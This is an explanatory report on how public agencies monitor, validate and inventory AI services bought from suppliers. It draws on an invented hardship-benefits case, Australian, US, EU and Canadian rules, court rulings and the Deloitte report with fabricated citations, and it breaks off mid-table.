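# How public agencies monitor, test and check AI services bought from outside suppliers

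## What an agency can and cannot see when it buys an AI service

Public agencies use artificial intelligence to sort applications, summarise case files, score risks and draft letters. An agency can build such a system itself or buy it as a service, which means that an outside company runs or maintains the system and the agency uses it, either on its own or as part of another product. The company that holds the contract with the agency is the supplier. The supplier may depend on a model developer, the company that trains the underlying model and decides when it changes. The agency may have no contract with the model developer.

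In 2025 the Auditor-General of New South Wales counted 357 AI tools across 21 of the 26 major state agencies under review, according to Mondaq's *NSW Government Bulletin*, which does not separate the tools agencies built from those they bought. The Digital Transformation Agency (2025), which advises the Australian Government on digital policy, released a technical standard for AI on 31 July 2025 that covers vendor products and managed services as well as in-house systems. Under the *Australian Government AI technical standard*, an agency that adopts the standard is accountable for meeting it, whoever built the system.

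In an invented example, a benefits agency buys a service built on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce new text in response to what it receives. Each month the service processes 10,000 applications for hardship payments. For each one, it drafts a summary and a recommendation to grant or refuse the payment, and an officer then signs the decision. The draft is the service's output, and the decision is the official act that affects the applicant, whether or not the officer followed the draft.

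### One application, from intake to signature

This example, also invented, follows one of the 10,000 applications. The applicant worked in a warehouse until her employer cut her hours to zero. She fills in the form and attaches two payslips, a bank statement and a long letter from the employer about the cut. At intake the agency has the full record: the form, the attachments, the time of receipt and her earlier claims.

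The agency's case system then sends the application to the supplier, which adds material before passing it to the language model. The supplier adds hidden instructions, called a system prompt, that set out what the draft must contain and which evidence should count most. Its software also searches a store of documents, here the payment rules, and copies passages that look relevant into the model's input. This step, called retrieval, does not change the model itself. The supplier chooses how many passages to fetch and where to cut a long attachment. In this example, the agency sees none of these settings.

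Other companies may add their own instructions. *Position is Power* (2025), a paper on system prompts as a source of bias, describes a chain in which each organisation can add instructions but can see only its own. If the outputs begin to disfavour one group, no organisation in the chain can tell whether the cause is its own instructions, someone else's, or the combination.

The assembled text goes to the model. The model developer holds the weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that determine what the model produces), the training data and the update schedule. In this example, neither the supplier nor the agency can inspect these. Both have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs.

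The draft returns through the supplier's filters, which can block or replace text. The supplier's logs record the full input, the passages that the search fetched, the model version and any filter that acted. The agency gets a half-page summary and the word "refuse". The summary gives the applicant's wage from the payslips but leaves out the employer's letter. This omission is a material error, which is a fault in an output that could change the decision or mislead the person who makes it.

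The officer reads the summary, perhaps opens the attachments, and signs the refusal. From this point the agency again holds the evidence, if it keeps it: the draft, the officer's edits, the signed decision and, months later, whether the applicant asked for a review and won. The supplier has the best view of how the service produced the draft, but it learns none of this unless the agency passes it on, so it cannot tell whether the draft led to a right decision.

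Some services do more than draft text. The Digital Transformation Agency defines an agent as software that selects and carries out actions through tools, towards set goals and within set permissions. If the hardship service could write to applicants for missing documents or schedule payments, the agency using it would have to account for those actions as well as the text, and the process might involve tools from more companies between intake and signature.

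*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) uses the term "accountability horizon", taken from 2023 work by Cobbe and colleagues, for the limited view that a company or agency has of the supply chain beyond its contractual partners. The benefits agency can see little beyond its supplier. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can also arise from the interaction of technologies that different companies built, and may appear only once the final user puts the system to work. The missing letter could be such a case. A limit on attachment length that suits short forms may do no harm until an applicant sends a long letter, and the agency is the first to receive the result.

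People disagree about who should answer for such a fault. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats a system built on a third-party model as a stack of layers in which different parties hold rights. It argues that recording a downstream body as the system's owner does not make that body responsible for layers it cannot control. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the user primarily responsible, but asks regulators to give more weight to the role of developers and integrators. Both positions mostly concern how to divide liability among the companies and the user. The refused applicant, however, has dealt only with the agency, whose officer signed the decision.

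### Three meanings of "visibility"

The benefits agency can truthfully say it has visibility of the hardship service because it has all 10,000 drafts on file, but it can see only the service's outputs. These records are useful, and an agency that doesn't keep drafts after the officer signs lacks even this. But the agency can't tell from a stored draft alone that it is wrong, because the summary that leaves out the employer's letter reads as fluently as a correct one.

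To measure how well the service performs overall, someone has to work out the right answer for a set of cases and count how often the drafts differ from it. Suppose that 300 of the month's 10,000 drafts, or 3 per cent, contain a material error. An agency that has estimated this rate from a sample can judge whether the service is good enough to keep. It still does not know which drafts outside the sample are wrong, so the estimate does not help the warehouse worker. An average can also hide bad results for some people. The Digital Transformation Agency gives the example of a cancer-detecting device that is 90 per cent accurate across a whole dataset but less accurate for a minority population. An agency can also have a performance figure without having any outputs on file, for example when a supplier reports the service's accuracy on another customer's cases.

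To explain one decision in the example, the agency has to understand both why the officer approved it and how the system produced the draft. It can ask the officer why she signed, but she may only be able to point to the draft. Santoro (2026), in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?*, argues that human reviewers often come at the end of a chain and may approve outputs without seeing the assumptions that shaped them. His essay is an opinion piece that uses an imaginary city as its example, and it is mainly about systems that act and adjust continuously. His point applies less strongly to the hardship officer, who can open the attachments and find the letter but cannot see the supplier's instructions.

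The omission has several possible technical causes. The supplier's software may have cut the letter before the model received it, an instruction may have ranked payslips above letters, or the model may have received the whole letter and still left it out of the draft. Each cause needs a different repair. The supplier's log could show whether the letter was cut, and the wording of the instructions would show any ranking, but neither would explain why a model that received the whole letter left it out. Rerunning the application may not help much either, because these systems can give different outputs for the same input.

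When an agency asks the companies for an explanation, the answer may lose accuracy along the supply chain. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) considers a downstream developer that must explain every prediction but cannot probe the upstream models as it would its own. The developer has to build its explanation from those the other providers give it, which makes it less accurate. The benefits agency is one step further down, as a customer of such a developer. For AI agents, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency suggests in *Whole of AI lifecycle* having the model write out its reasoning step by step and keeping the text. This text can help a reviewer find a mistake, but it is also model output, and keeping it does not establish that the stated reasons produced the recommendation.

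Even a complete explanation of this one refusal would not tell the agency the overall rate. If the agency learned that the software had cut the letter short, it would have good reason to look for other long letters, but it would still have to count them to find the rate.

### Two senses of "validation"

Officials use "validate" for two of the activities just described. A manager may say that the supplier has validated the service, meaning there is evidence that it works, and also that an officer validates each recommendation, meaning a person looks at it before signing. A supplier can then offer officers' daily checks as proof that the service is sound, or an agency can treat a good test result as a reason to check less.

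The Australian standard follows an international one, ISO/IEC 22989, in defining validation as confirmation, by objective evidence, that a system fulfils the requirements for a specific intended use. An official's check of a single output before it takes effect is better called human review.

Validation requires evidence for one stated use, so evidence that the hardship service summarises tax letters well would not validate it for hardship claims. The standard separates validation from verification, which confirms only that a system fulfils its specified requirements. The service could return every draft in the right format within ten seconds, as its specification demands, and still be unfit for deciding who gets a payment. The machine-learning term "validation dataset" can also mislead buyers, because it means the data with which developers compare candidate models. Good results on that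 dataset show which of a supplier's models did best on it, and may show nothing about hardship applications.

### Who does what under the Australian standard

The layers in the example belong to different parties, so it matters which checks an agency can carry out alone. The Australian standard gives an unusually explicit answer. In the Digital Transformation Agency's *Use case assessment*, staff tried the standard against a selection of government uses of AI, from proofs of concept to systems in operation, and sorted them by who built and ran each part:

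- **Fully built and managed in-house.** The agency builds the system from scratch.
- **Partially built and fully managed in-house.** The agency takes a ready-made model, such as a language model, and runs it itself, with or without its own instructions and retrieval.
- **Largely built and managed externally.** The agency buys a system that a third party manages. The standard's example is Copilot, Microsoft's assistant.
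- **Incidental usage.** AI comes as a minor feature of ordinary software, such as a grammar check.

For each pattern, the assessment shows how the standard applies to every stage of a system's life. "Applicable" means the standard's requirements apply in full. "Conditional" means they apply, but meeting them may require an agreement with the outside provider, or rigorous testing and monitoring.

| Stages | Fully in-house | Partially built, run in-house | Largely built and managed externally | Incidental usage |
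|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole lifecycle, design, monitoring, decommissioning | Applicable | Applicable | Applicable | Outside the standard |
| Data, training | Applicable | Conditional | Conditional | Outside the standard |
| Evaluation, integration, deployment | Applicable | Applicable | Conditional | Outside the standard |

The hardship service belongs in the third pattern. Five of the nine stages are conditional for it, but the agency is not exempt from them. Where the agency cannot do the work itself, it has to get the supplier to agree to do it or find out what it can by testing. Both are much easier to arrange before the agency signs the contract than after.

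An agency that uses an outside provider probably cannot implement every criterion in the standard, although the standard's introduction says that using one does not prevent this. One required criterion in the data stage is to measure how representative the model's dataset is. The benefits agency cannot do this for a language model whose developer does not share the training data. It can ask for documents, or it can test whether the drafts treat some groups of applicants worse than others. The standard calls testing for bias critical where a supplier's documentation is insufficient.

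Design applies in full, even if the supplier finished its product years earlier. For a buyer, design means defining the problem, the intended use, the measures of success and the controls that officials will have. The benefits agency must decide for itself what counts as a material error in a hardship draft, because no supplier can settle that from general accuracy figures.

Monitoring, the repeated measurement of a service and its results while it is in use, also applies in full. This is reasonable because, as the path of the single application shows, the agency holds the inputs, outputs, officers' actions and outcomes that monitoring needs most. But the causes of change often lie in the conditional stages. The standard requires agencies to monitor for drift, which is a change in performance over time caused by changes in the cases, the surroundings or the model. Advice to understand automatic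 model updates, and whether an agency can switch them off, belongs to the deployment stage, where the agency depends on the supplier. If the model developer replaces the model and nobody tells the agency, the agency's own measurements may be its only warning.

An agency may also need the supplier's help to meet requirements that are "applicable". The whole-lifecycle requirements include end-to-end auditability and an explanation of the system's capabilities and limits. For the hardship service, both depend on logs and documents that the supplier holds.

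The two middle columns may describe the same language model, but they differ in who runs the layers around it. When the agency runs them, evaluation, integration and deployment move from conditional to applicable. If the benefits agency wrote its own instructions and ran its own retrieval, it could check within the hour whether its software had cut the employer's letter. It would also need staff to build and maintain these layers, and it still could not see the weights. If it also fine-tuned the model (adjusted it with additional training), responsibility for applying the standard would move from the vendor to the agency, according to the assessment. *Law at the Speed of AI* notes a similar rule in the EU's AI Act, which treats a downstream party that substantially modifies a high-risk system as its provider.

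The standard does not cover incidental usage, so the boundary between incidental usage and the third pattern matters. A "summarise" button added in an update to the agency's case-management software may look incidental until officers begin to rely on it for decisions. An agency therefore has to know which products contain AI before it can place them in the table.

The published assessment does not give the number or names of the cases behind the table, so it is better read as the Digital Transformation Agency's considered view of how to divide the work than as a finding about how suppliers behave. That division still applies. When the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) added guidance on agents on 4 June 2026, it referred agencies back to the same assessment for how to apply the standard. The new guidance widens what agencies should monitor to the whole of a system built from agents, including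 agents and tools that run in other organisations' systems. Part of that system lies beyond the accountability horizon, where the buying agency can monitor only what its suppliers agree to report.

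## What an agency must be able to show about its decisions

In most legal systems, an agency that refuses someone a benefit must explain why and give them a fair chance to show that the refusal is wrong. The decision must also come from the official with the legal power to make it. These duties are much older than AI, but they are harder to meet when an AI service drafts the recommendation.

"The evidence did not establish hardship" would be a poor reason for the officer in the example to give, because she signed the refusal based on a summary that left out the strongest evidence. The applicant needs to know what the agency relied on. If the refusal letter cites only her payslips, she can send the employer's letter again, but she can't know that the service left it out the first time and may do so again.

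In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), Australia's Full Federal Court considered a computer-generated letter that appeared to release a taxpayer from interest on his debt. The majority held that the tax office had made no decision because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one, so the taxpayer, who had relied on the letter, lost. The letter was produced from a template, without AI, but on the majority's reasoning an agency may have to prove what its officer considered as well as what she signed.

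### The American rules for high-impact AI

US federal agencies work under *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21), a memo issued by the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on 3 April 2025. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output serves as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, among other things, a person's access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it is used as a principal basis for ruling on requests for critical federal benefits, but an agency can rebut that presumption in writing. Having an officer sign each decision is not enough by itself to rebut it, because AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

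A high-impact use has to meet seven minimum practices:

- **Testing before use.** An agency that cannot see the code, model or data must test in another way. It can query the service and observe the outputs, or give the supplier test data and obtain the results.
- **Impact assessment.** This covers the purpose, the data, the costs and the effects on privacy and civil rights. A reviewer inside the agency who took no part in the development comments on it, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
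- **Monitoring.** It must be able to detect changes to the system after deployment, and changes in the data or the context of use.
- **Training.** Staff who work with the outputs need periodic training specific to the service.
- **Oversight.** Human oversight must suit the stakes, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- **Appeal.** People affected must have timely human review and a chance to appeal, "when appropriate".
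- **Feedback.** Users and the public need a way to comment on the use.

An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of these requirements for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify the waiver every year, report it to OMB within 30 days and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them.

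M-25-21 remained in force in autumn 2026. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026), a memo dated 27 August, gives precedence to M-25-21 wherever the two conflict. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added terms for language-model contracts, and a companion memo, M-25-22, covers buying AI more generally. Searches for later amendments should also include the term "Super Intelligence", which an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence" in most official documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

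Whether the seven practices apply to a service like the one in the example depends on whether its output is a "principal basis" for the decision. OPM has given the fullest reading of that phrase, though only for hiring and only as its own view. It looks at what actually justifies the decision. If the software summarises an applicant's documents and points to the originals, and an official reads those originals and reaches her own conclusion, OPM would generally not count the summary as a principal basis. If officials in practice approve the output without reviewing the underlying record, the use is high-impact whatever the procedure manual requires. OPM asks for particular care with adverse recommendations, because an official whose written reasons merely repeat the software's has not supplied a justification of her own.

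By analogy, the hardship service would be high-impact if officers usually sign from the summary, and might not be if they usually open the attachments. To classify the service correctly, the agency needs to know which they do and have records to prove it. It also has a motive to assume that officers open the attachments, because a service outside the high-impact class is exempt from all seven practices.

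Agencies' published inventories of AI uses give some reason to worry about this. FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’* reported that the Department of Health and Human Services classed two of its nearly 450 uses as high-impact, compared with 23 per cent of uses at Homeland Security and 59 per cent at Veterans Affairs. Different missions could explain part of the gap, and FedScoop did not establish that the health department had misclassified anything. But in July 2026 Homeland Security moved several uses out of the high-impact class. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reported that the department gave no justification for reclassifying one of them, a border-control app for travellers, and erased the risk-management entries it had previously filled in for the app.

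Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the practices in place or stop using the AI concerned. FedScoop questioned 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found that some had complied, some had reclassified their uses and a few appeared to have missed the deadline. Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses. The State Department's inventory gave no information about an appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. Agencies write these entries themselves, and an outsider cannot judge from a completed field how good the test or the appeal was.

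Formal waivers were rare, perhaps because reclassifying a use is easier. Homeland Security has since let its chief AI officer waive any requirement of its own AI directive, including the list of prohibited uses. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that this power does not extend to law or governmentwide policy, so M-25-21 still binds the department. Critics quoted in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* doubt that this limit will restrain a determined official. The directive still bans denying government benefits based solely on AI output. That ban might achieve little in the hardship example, because an officer signs every refusal.

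A refused applicant cannot enforce any of this directly. OMB states that the memo governs agencies' own use of AI and creates no rights for the public. The memo also does not bind the states, which run many benefit programmes. An applicant who goes to court must rely on older law, above all the constitutional guarantee of due process, which requires fair procedure before government takes away a person's liberty or property.

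### The European duties and their new dates

The EU has made comparable duties law and given affected people a right of their own. Under the AI Act, an organisation that uses a system is its deployer, and the company that develops it or puts it on the market is its provider. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. A provider can claim an exemption for a system that performs only a preparatory task, unless the system profiles people. A service that assesses an applicant's finances and recommends refusal would probably not qualify for the exemption.

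Under Article 26, the deployer of a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to exercise it. It must monitor the system and, if the system appears to present a risk, suspend it and notify the provider. It must also tell people when it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them. The deployer must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but only those under its control. The supplier controls the hardship service's logs, and an appeal may come after more than six months.

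Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they first use such a system. The assessment describes the process in which the agency will use the system, the people it is likely to affect, the specific risks of harm to them, how humans will oversee it, and what the agency will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

Article 86 matters most to refused applicants. When an adverse decision based on a high-risk system's output has legal or similarly significant effects, the person affected can obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers such decisions even when an official signs them.

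Most of these duties have not yet begun. An amending regulation, the AI Omnibus, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026, days before the original start date of 2 August. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for most of the Act's Chapter III obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that these systems include those governing access to essential services, and gives 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products such as machinery. The hardship service would fall under the December 2027 date.

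Articles 26 and 27 are in Chapter III, so their application date moved with the rest of that chapter. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it has arguably applied since August 2026. The argument against this is that Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them are in Chapter III. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, an agency would be unwise to assume that it can refuse requests under Article 86 until December 2027.

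Systems already in use when the duties begin may have longer to comply. The Act as adopted in 2024 gave those intended for public authorities until 2 August 2030, unless a significant design change brought them under the rules sooner. In the meantime, EU data-protection law applies in full, and the strongest ruling so far on commercial secrecy was made under that law.

### Canada's right to open the box

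Canada's federal government dealt with secrecy when buying systems. In 2019 the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that sets management rules for departments, issued its Directive on Automated Decision-Making. The directive covers systems that assist an official's judgement as well as those that replace it, so it would apply to the hardship service. Departments rate each system's impact on a four-level scale, and a human must make the final decision for systems in the top two levels.

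The directive is unusually strict about proprietary software. If a department uses it in such a system, the original terms require the supplier to deliver all released versions to the department, which must safeguard them. The government keeps the right to access and test the software when necessary for an audit, investigation or court proceeding, subject to safeguards against disclosure, and it may authorise outside experts to examine it. A Canadian department that met these terms could not truthfully tell a judge that only the supplier was able to inspect the software.

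Those terms suit software that a supplier can hand over. They are harder to apply to a language model running on its developer's computers, because the supplier cannot deliver weights it does not hold. The supplier could still deliver its own instructions, retrieval settings and filters.

Departments must also give people a meaningful explanation of how and why they reached a decision. Since a 2023 revision, the explanation has had to cover the system's role, the criteria it applied, the output it produced and the main factors behind the decision. A June 2025 revision gave departments a year to make existing systems meet its new requirements, and that year has passed. The directive is an instruction to departments, and a refused applicant in Canada would normally challenge the decision under general administrative law.

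### When secrecy and explanation meet in court

Houston's school district rated teachers with EVAAS, a statistical system from SAS that estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test scores. The district used low ratings as grounds for ending contracts. SAS treated the software as a trade secret and withheld it from both the district and the teachers. The district did not check the scores, and it acknowledged that it would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score because a new analysis could change everyone else's.

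In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court held that the teachers could take their due process claim to trial because they had no meaningful way to verify scores that could lead to their dismissal. The judge did not order the supplier, SAS, to reveal its algorithms. He reasoned that if a public body has a policy of basing high-stakes decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the algorithms stay secret. The direct loss therefore falls on the agency, which can no longer use the service, rather than on the supplier.

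The ruling came from a single trial-level court and only allowed the claim to proceed. The judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims. The parties settled later that year, so no court finally decided whether the district had violated due process. The district agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable.

Idaho's health department used a formula to set home-care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities on Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes. When some budgets fell sharply, the department at first refused to disclose the formula, calling it a trade secret. A lawsuit forced the department to disclose it, and experts then found serious weaknesses in the data behind it. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), a federal judge held that the formula was too unreliable and that participants had no material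 standards by which to challenge their budgets. He ordered the department to fix the system but did not forbid it to use a formula.

The Idaho department ran the formula itself, so it could repair the formula when the court required it to. The benefits agency in the example would depend on its supplier for repairs. The Idaho claimants were also already receiving the benefit, just as the Houston teachers already had jobs. American courts protect existing entitlements more firmly than new applications, and the US Supreme Court has never settled how far due process protects a first-time applicant.

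In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to allot hours of home care. Litigation revealed that a supplier's mistake had caused the software to mishandle conditions including cerebral palsy. A state judge struck down the scheme in 2018 because officials had not given the public proper notice of the new rule, so the case is weak authority for a right to explanation. But the errors came to light only after the claimants' lawyers were able to question people who understood the software.

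The Wisconsin Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *State v. Loomis* (2016), upholding Eric Loomis's sentence. The sentencing judge had a report from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rated Loomis a high risk for reoffending. Its maker, Northpointe, kept how it weighted the factors secret from Loomis and the court. Loomis argued that this prevented him from testing the accuracy of information used to sentence him.

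The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected the argument, finding that on the facts of this case the secret weighting had not made the sentence unfair. The score came largely from public records of the defendant's past and from his own answers, and he could check both against the report and correct any errors. The trial judge had also given independent reasons for the sentence and later explained that it would have been the same without the score.

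The court attached conditions to its approval. Judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and every report must carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem in the case. Her point exposes a weakness in the majority's reasoning, because a defendant who confirms that every input is correct still cannot detect whether the tool weights those inputs wrongly.

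The benefits agency would struggle to use *Loomis* as a defence. It would have to show the applicant which of her documents reached the model, which it cannot do without the supplier's log. It would also have to show that the officer had her own grounds for the decision, and an officer who read only the summary would have few.

The EU's Court of Justice dealt with secrecy more directly in case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When she asked how the assessment worked, Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrets to limit its answer. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how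 far different personal data would have changed the result might be.

A company cannot override this right simply by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed material to the data-protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in access and decides how much the person may see. The person will not necessarily see the algorithm itself.

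The right belongs to people subject to solely automated decisions, so an agency might argue that its officer makes the decision. That argument is risky because the same court held earlier, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21, decided in 2023), that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it. Neither case concerned a public benefit or a drafted recommendation, and how strongly an officer draws on a draft is a question of fact. The Idaho department and the Houston district had relied heavily on the number, the judge in *Loomis* had not, and OPM applies much the same test in its reading of "principal basis". An agency that argues that its officers decide will need evidence of how they work.

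### What the agency in the example must produce on appeal

If the warehouse worker appeals, the benefits agency should be able to put the following in front of whoever hears the case:

- **The application as it arrived**, with the employer's letter and the time of receipt.
- **The draft that the officer saw, and any changes she made.** US agencies should take care here. NARA's *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials*, from the National Archives, makes an agency's reliance on AI material in decision-making one factor in whether it is a federal record, but also allows agencies to destroy some intermediate records once the later record exists.
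- **The officer's own reasons**, tied to the evidence and the payment rules, with proof that she had the legal power to decide and had opened the documents she cites.
- **A plain account of the service's part in the refusal**, including which documents reached the model and whether the letter could have changed the recommendation.
- **Evidence that the service was fit for hardship claims** at the time of the refusal, with the test results and recent monitoring figures.
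- **The supplier's logs and instructions**, or a contractual right to obtain them for a judge to examine in confidence.
- **A reviewer who can change the result**, and who works from the full application instead of the summary.

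## Finding the AI services already in use

The benefits agency can start assembling that file for the hardship service because it bought the service deliberately and has a contract for it. But the same applications may also be handled by other AI that nobody at the agency chose. When the National Archives of Australia surveyed 175 government agencies in late 2025, 87 per cent said they used AI, according to IDM's *Agencies Slow To Apply AI To Records Work*. That figure can only include AI use the agencies knew about.

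### How AI enters unnoticed

An ordinary software update can bring AI into an office that never ordered it. In January 2025, Google added its Gemini assistant, until then a paid extra, to its standard Workspace plans for businesses. The customer signs no new contract for such an update, so the procurement team has nothing to review. A "summarise" button could appear in the benefits agency's case system this way months before the IT department learns about it.

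A contractor may use AI in work that it delivers as a finished product. If the benefits agency pays an outside firm to assess applicants' health, and the firm's doctors begin drafting their reports with a language model, the agency receives the same kind of document as before. The Digital Government Hub's *AI Governance Handbook*, a template for public agencies, warns that consultants may be using AI to write reports or analyse data on an agency's behalf, and advises agencies to ask them. A standard AI clause may not cover this use. The US General Services Administration's clause, for example, excludes contractors' internal use.

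Staff can also paste a long letter into a public chatbot. Australia's Department of Finance tries to control this according to how sensitive the data is. Under its 2026 guidance, described in IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, staff may not put personal information into public tools such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They must disclose AI content that significantly influences a decision, but not routine summarising that they review themselves. This distinction is hard to apply because a routine summary can also influence a decision, as the warehouse worker's did when it led to her refusal.

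Finally, a company can change the model inside a product without changing the product's name or contract. In September 2025, Microsoft began offering Anthropic's models alongside OpenAI's in Copilot. An agency that had listed OpenAI as Copilot's only model supplier would have had to correct its records once an administrator switched on the new models. Microsoft announced that change, but an agency can discover an unannounced one only by testing.

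Some rules may not require a review when a model is replaced, even if the agency knows about the change. *1. Basic information*, from the Digital Transformation Agency's impact assessment guidance, has agencies review their assessment when an AI use enters a new stage of its life or when its scope, function or operational context changes significantly. A new model that does the same job arguably meets neither condition. The Digital Government Hub template is safer here because a supplier's new version can trigger a review, as a new purchase does.

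### Deloitte's report for an Australian department

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the IT system behind its welfare penalties. The contract was worth about A$440,000 (US$290,000). Deloitte had to compare the system's code with legislation and policy. The department agreed to let Deloitte use a ChatGPT-based tool for the code analysis, under the department's licence and in its own cloud account.

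Deloitte also used AI for two tasks without telling the department. Shortly before delivering the report, its staff used ChatGPT and MyAssist, an in-house tool built on OpenAI models, to shorten a summary of a Federal Court case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte described both tasks in a letter of 2 September 2025, now public in the Department of Finance's *FOI 25-26/084*.

By then the report, dated 4 July, had been on the department's website for weeks. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, had noticed that it cited a book by Lisa Burton Crawford, a law professor at the same university. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He immediately suspected that AI had invented it, according to *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025). Rudge found up to 20 errors, including a fabricated quotation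 from a judge, according to *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, an Associated Press story published by Castanet. He alerted the media, and on 22 August the *Australian Financial Review* asked Deloitte about four references that appeared to be wrong.

Deloitte apologised to the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) and attributed the errors to poor transcription. It told the Department of Finance in a letter that it had also told DEWR the cause. DEWR disputed this in its reply of 8 September, published in its *Documents released under FOI*, saying that Deloitte had at no point attributed the errors to generative AI. DEWR also noted that Deloitte had acknowledged not following its own policy on telling clients about AI use. DEWR demanded the return of the final instalment, A$97,587.11.

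Deloitte repaid that sum, about 22 per cent of the contract price. The figure became public at a Senate hearing on 8 October, where the Department of Finance also admitted learning of the errors from the press, according to the Australian Greens' *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025). The Greens called for a full refund, so they are not a neutral source, but their figure matches the department's letter.

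The department published a corrected report on 3 October. Its web page for the report described the changes as "a small number of corrections to references and footnotes" (Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*, 2025), but Deloitte's covering letter shows that the summary of the court case had also been revised. According to the letter, the methodology now records the use of AI on the code, which the department had approved. The letter lists no disclosure of the other two tasks, so the public was apparently not told about the AI use that Deloitte itself had linked to the errors.

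Deloitte's accounts of its own checking also differ. On 2 September it wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output and missed some errors. In a letter to the department on 14 October, Deloitte's chief executive apologised and accepted that the firm had not followed appropriate review and oversight processes (Deloitte, 2025). The department replaced the report again on 3 February 2026. In December 2025 officials were still reviewing Deloitte's listing as an approved government supplier, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Fortune (2025) had by then reported a similar case involving a Deloitte report for a government in Canada.

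Deloitte maintains that the errors did not affect its findings, and the department stands by those findings. Rudge responds that misquoting a judge matters a good deal in what was effectively an audit of legal compliance.

The timing matters most for an inventory. The department had asked about AI, assessed a proposal and approved a tool, so an entry made then would have been accurate, but the undeclared use came at the very end of the job. An agency therefore has to ask again on delivery, about small tasks such as formatting as well as the main analysis. It should also check a few references itself, since a library catalogue search would have exposed the invented books.

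### Building the inventory

The benefits agency should start from its decisions, because a list of products will miss any AI that nobody recognises as a product. For each kind of decision, someone asks the officers who make it what they read before signing and who or what wrote it. This can reveal all four routes. Officers will be more open about public chatbots if the agency promises not to punish what they report by a certain date. According to the ANU School of Cybernetics, Australia's agriculture department already requires staff to report AI use to the division that keeps its register, but an officer who has already broken a rule by using AI has little reason to follow a reporting rule.

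The agency then writes to every current supplier, including those that do not sell technology:

- Which AI features does the product contain, including any that are switched off or that our staff can switch on themselves?
- Which model does each feature use, in which version, and who develops it?
- How often does the model change, and can we stay on the current one?
- Where do you store what we send and what the model returns, and do you use either for future models?
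- Did you or a subcontractor use AI in preparing this work, for which tasks, and who checked the results?

The third and fourth questions follow the Digital Government Hub handbook, which also suggests asking bidders to report any proposed use of AI even when the tender does not mention it. Its test for AI is deliberately broad. A product may count if it uses data to give predictions, recommendations or insights, adds to or replaces human judgement, or is marketed with words such as "personalized" and "adaptive". This will include some harmless software, which the agency can quickly rule out.

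Agencies can check the answers against network and spending records. Web logs show visits to public chatbots, and the list of outside apps that staff have connected to their work accounts often includes transcription and writing tools. Card statements and expense claims show small subscriptions, and licence renewals may list AI add-ons separately. Free tools and bundled features don't appear in spending records. A network log that shows no AI use is weak evidence that there is none, because it will miss a contractor's use, a chatbot on an officer's own phone, and the hardship supplier's calls to its model developer, which run between other companies' computers.

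Australian agencies already have to keep an internal register. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Standard for accountability* requires one that names an accountable owner for each use within the policy's scope, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *AI use case impact assessment* adds a risk rating. An agency that wants to monitor its services needs more than this. An entry for the hardship service, with illustrative contents, might look like this:

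| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Summarise hardship applications and recommend grant or refusal |
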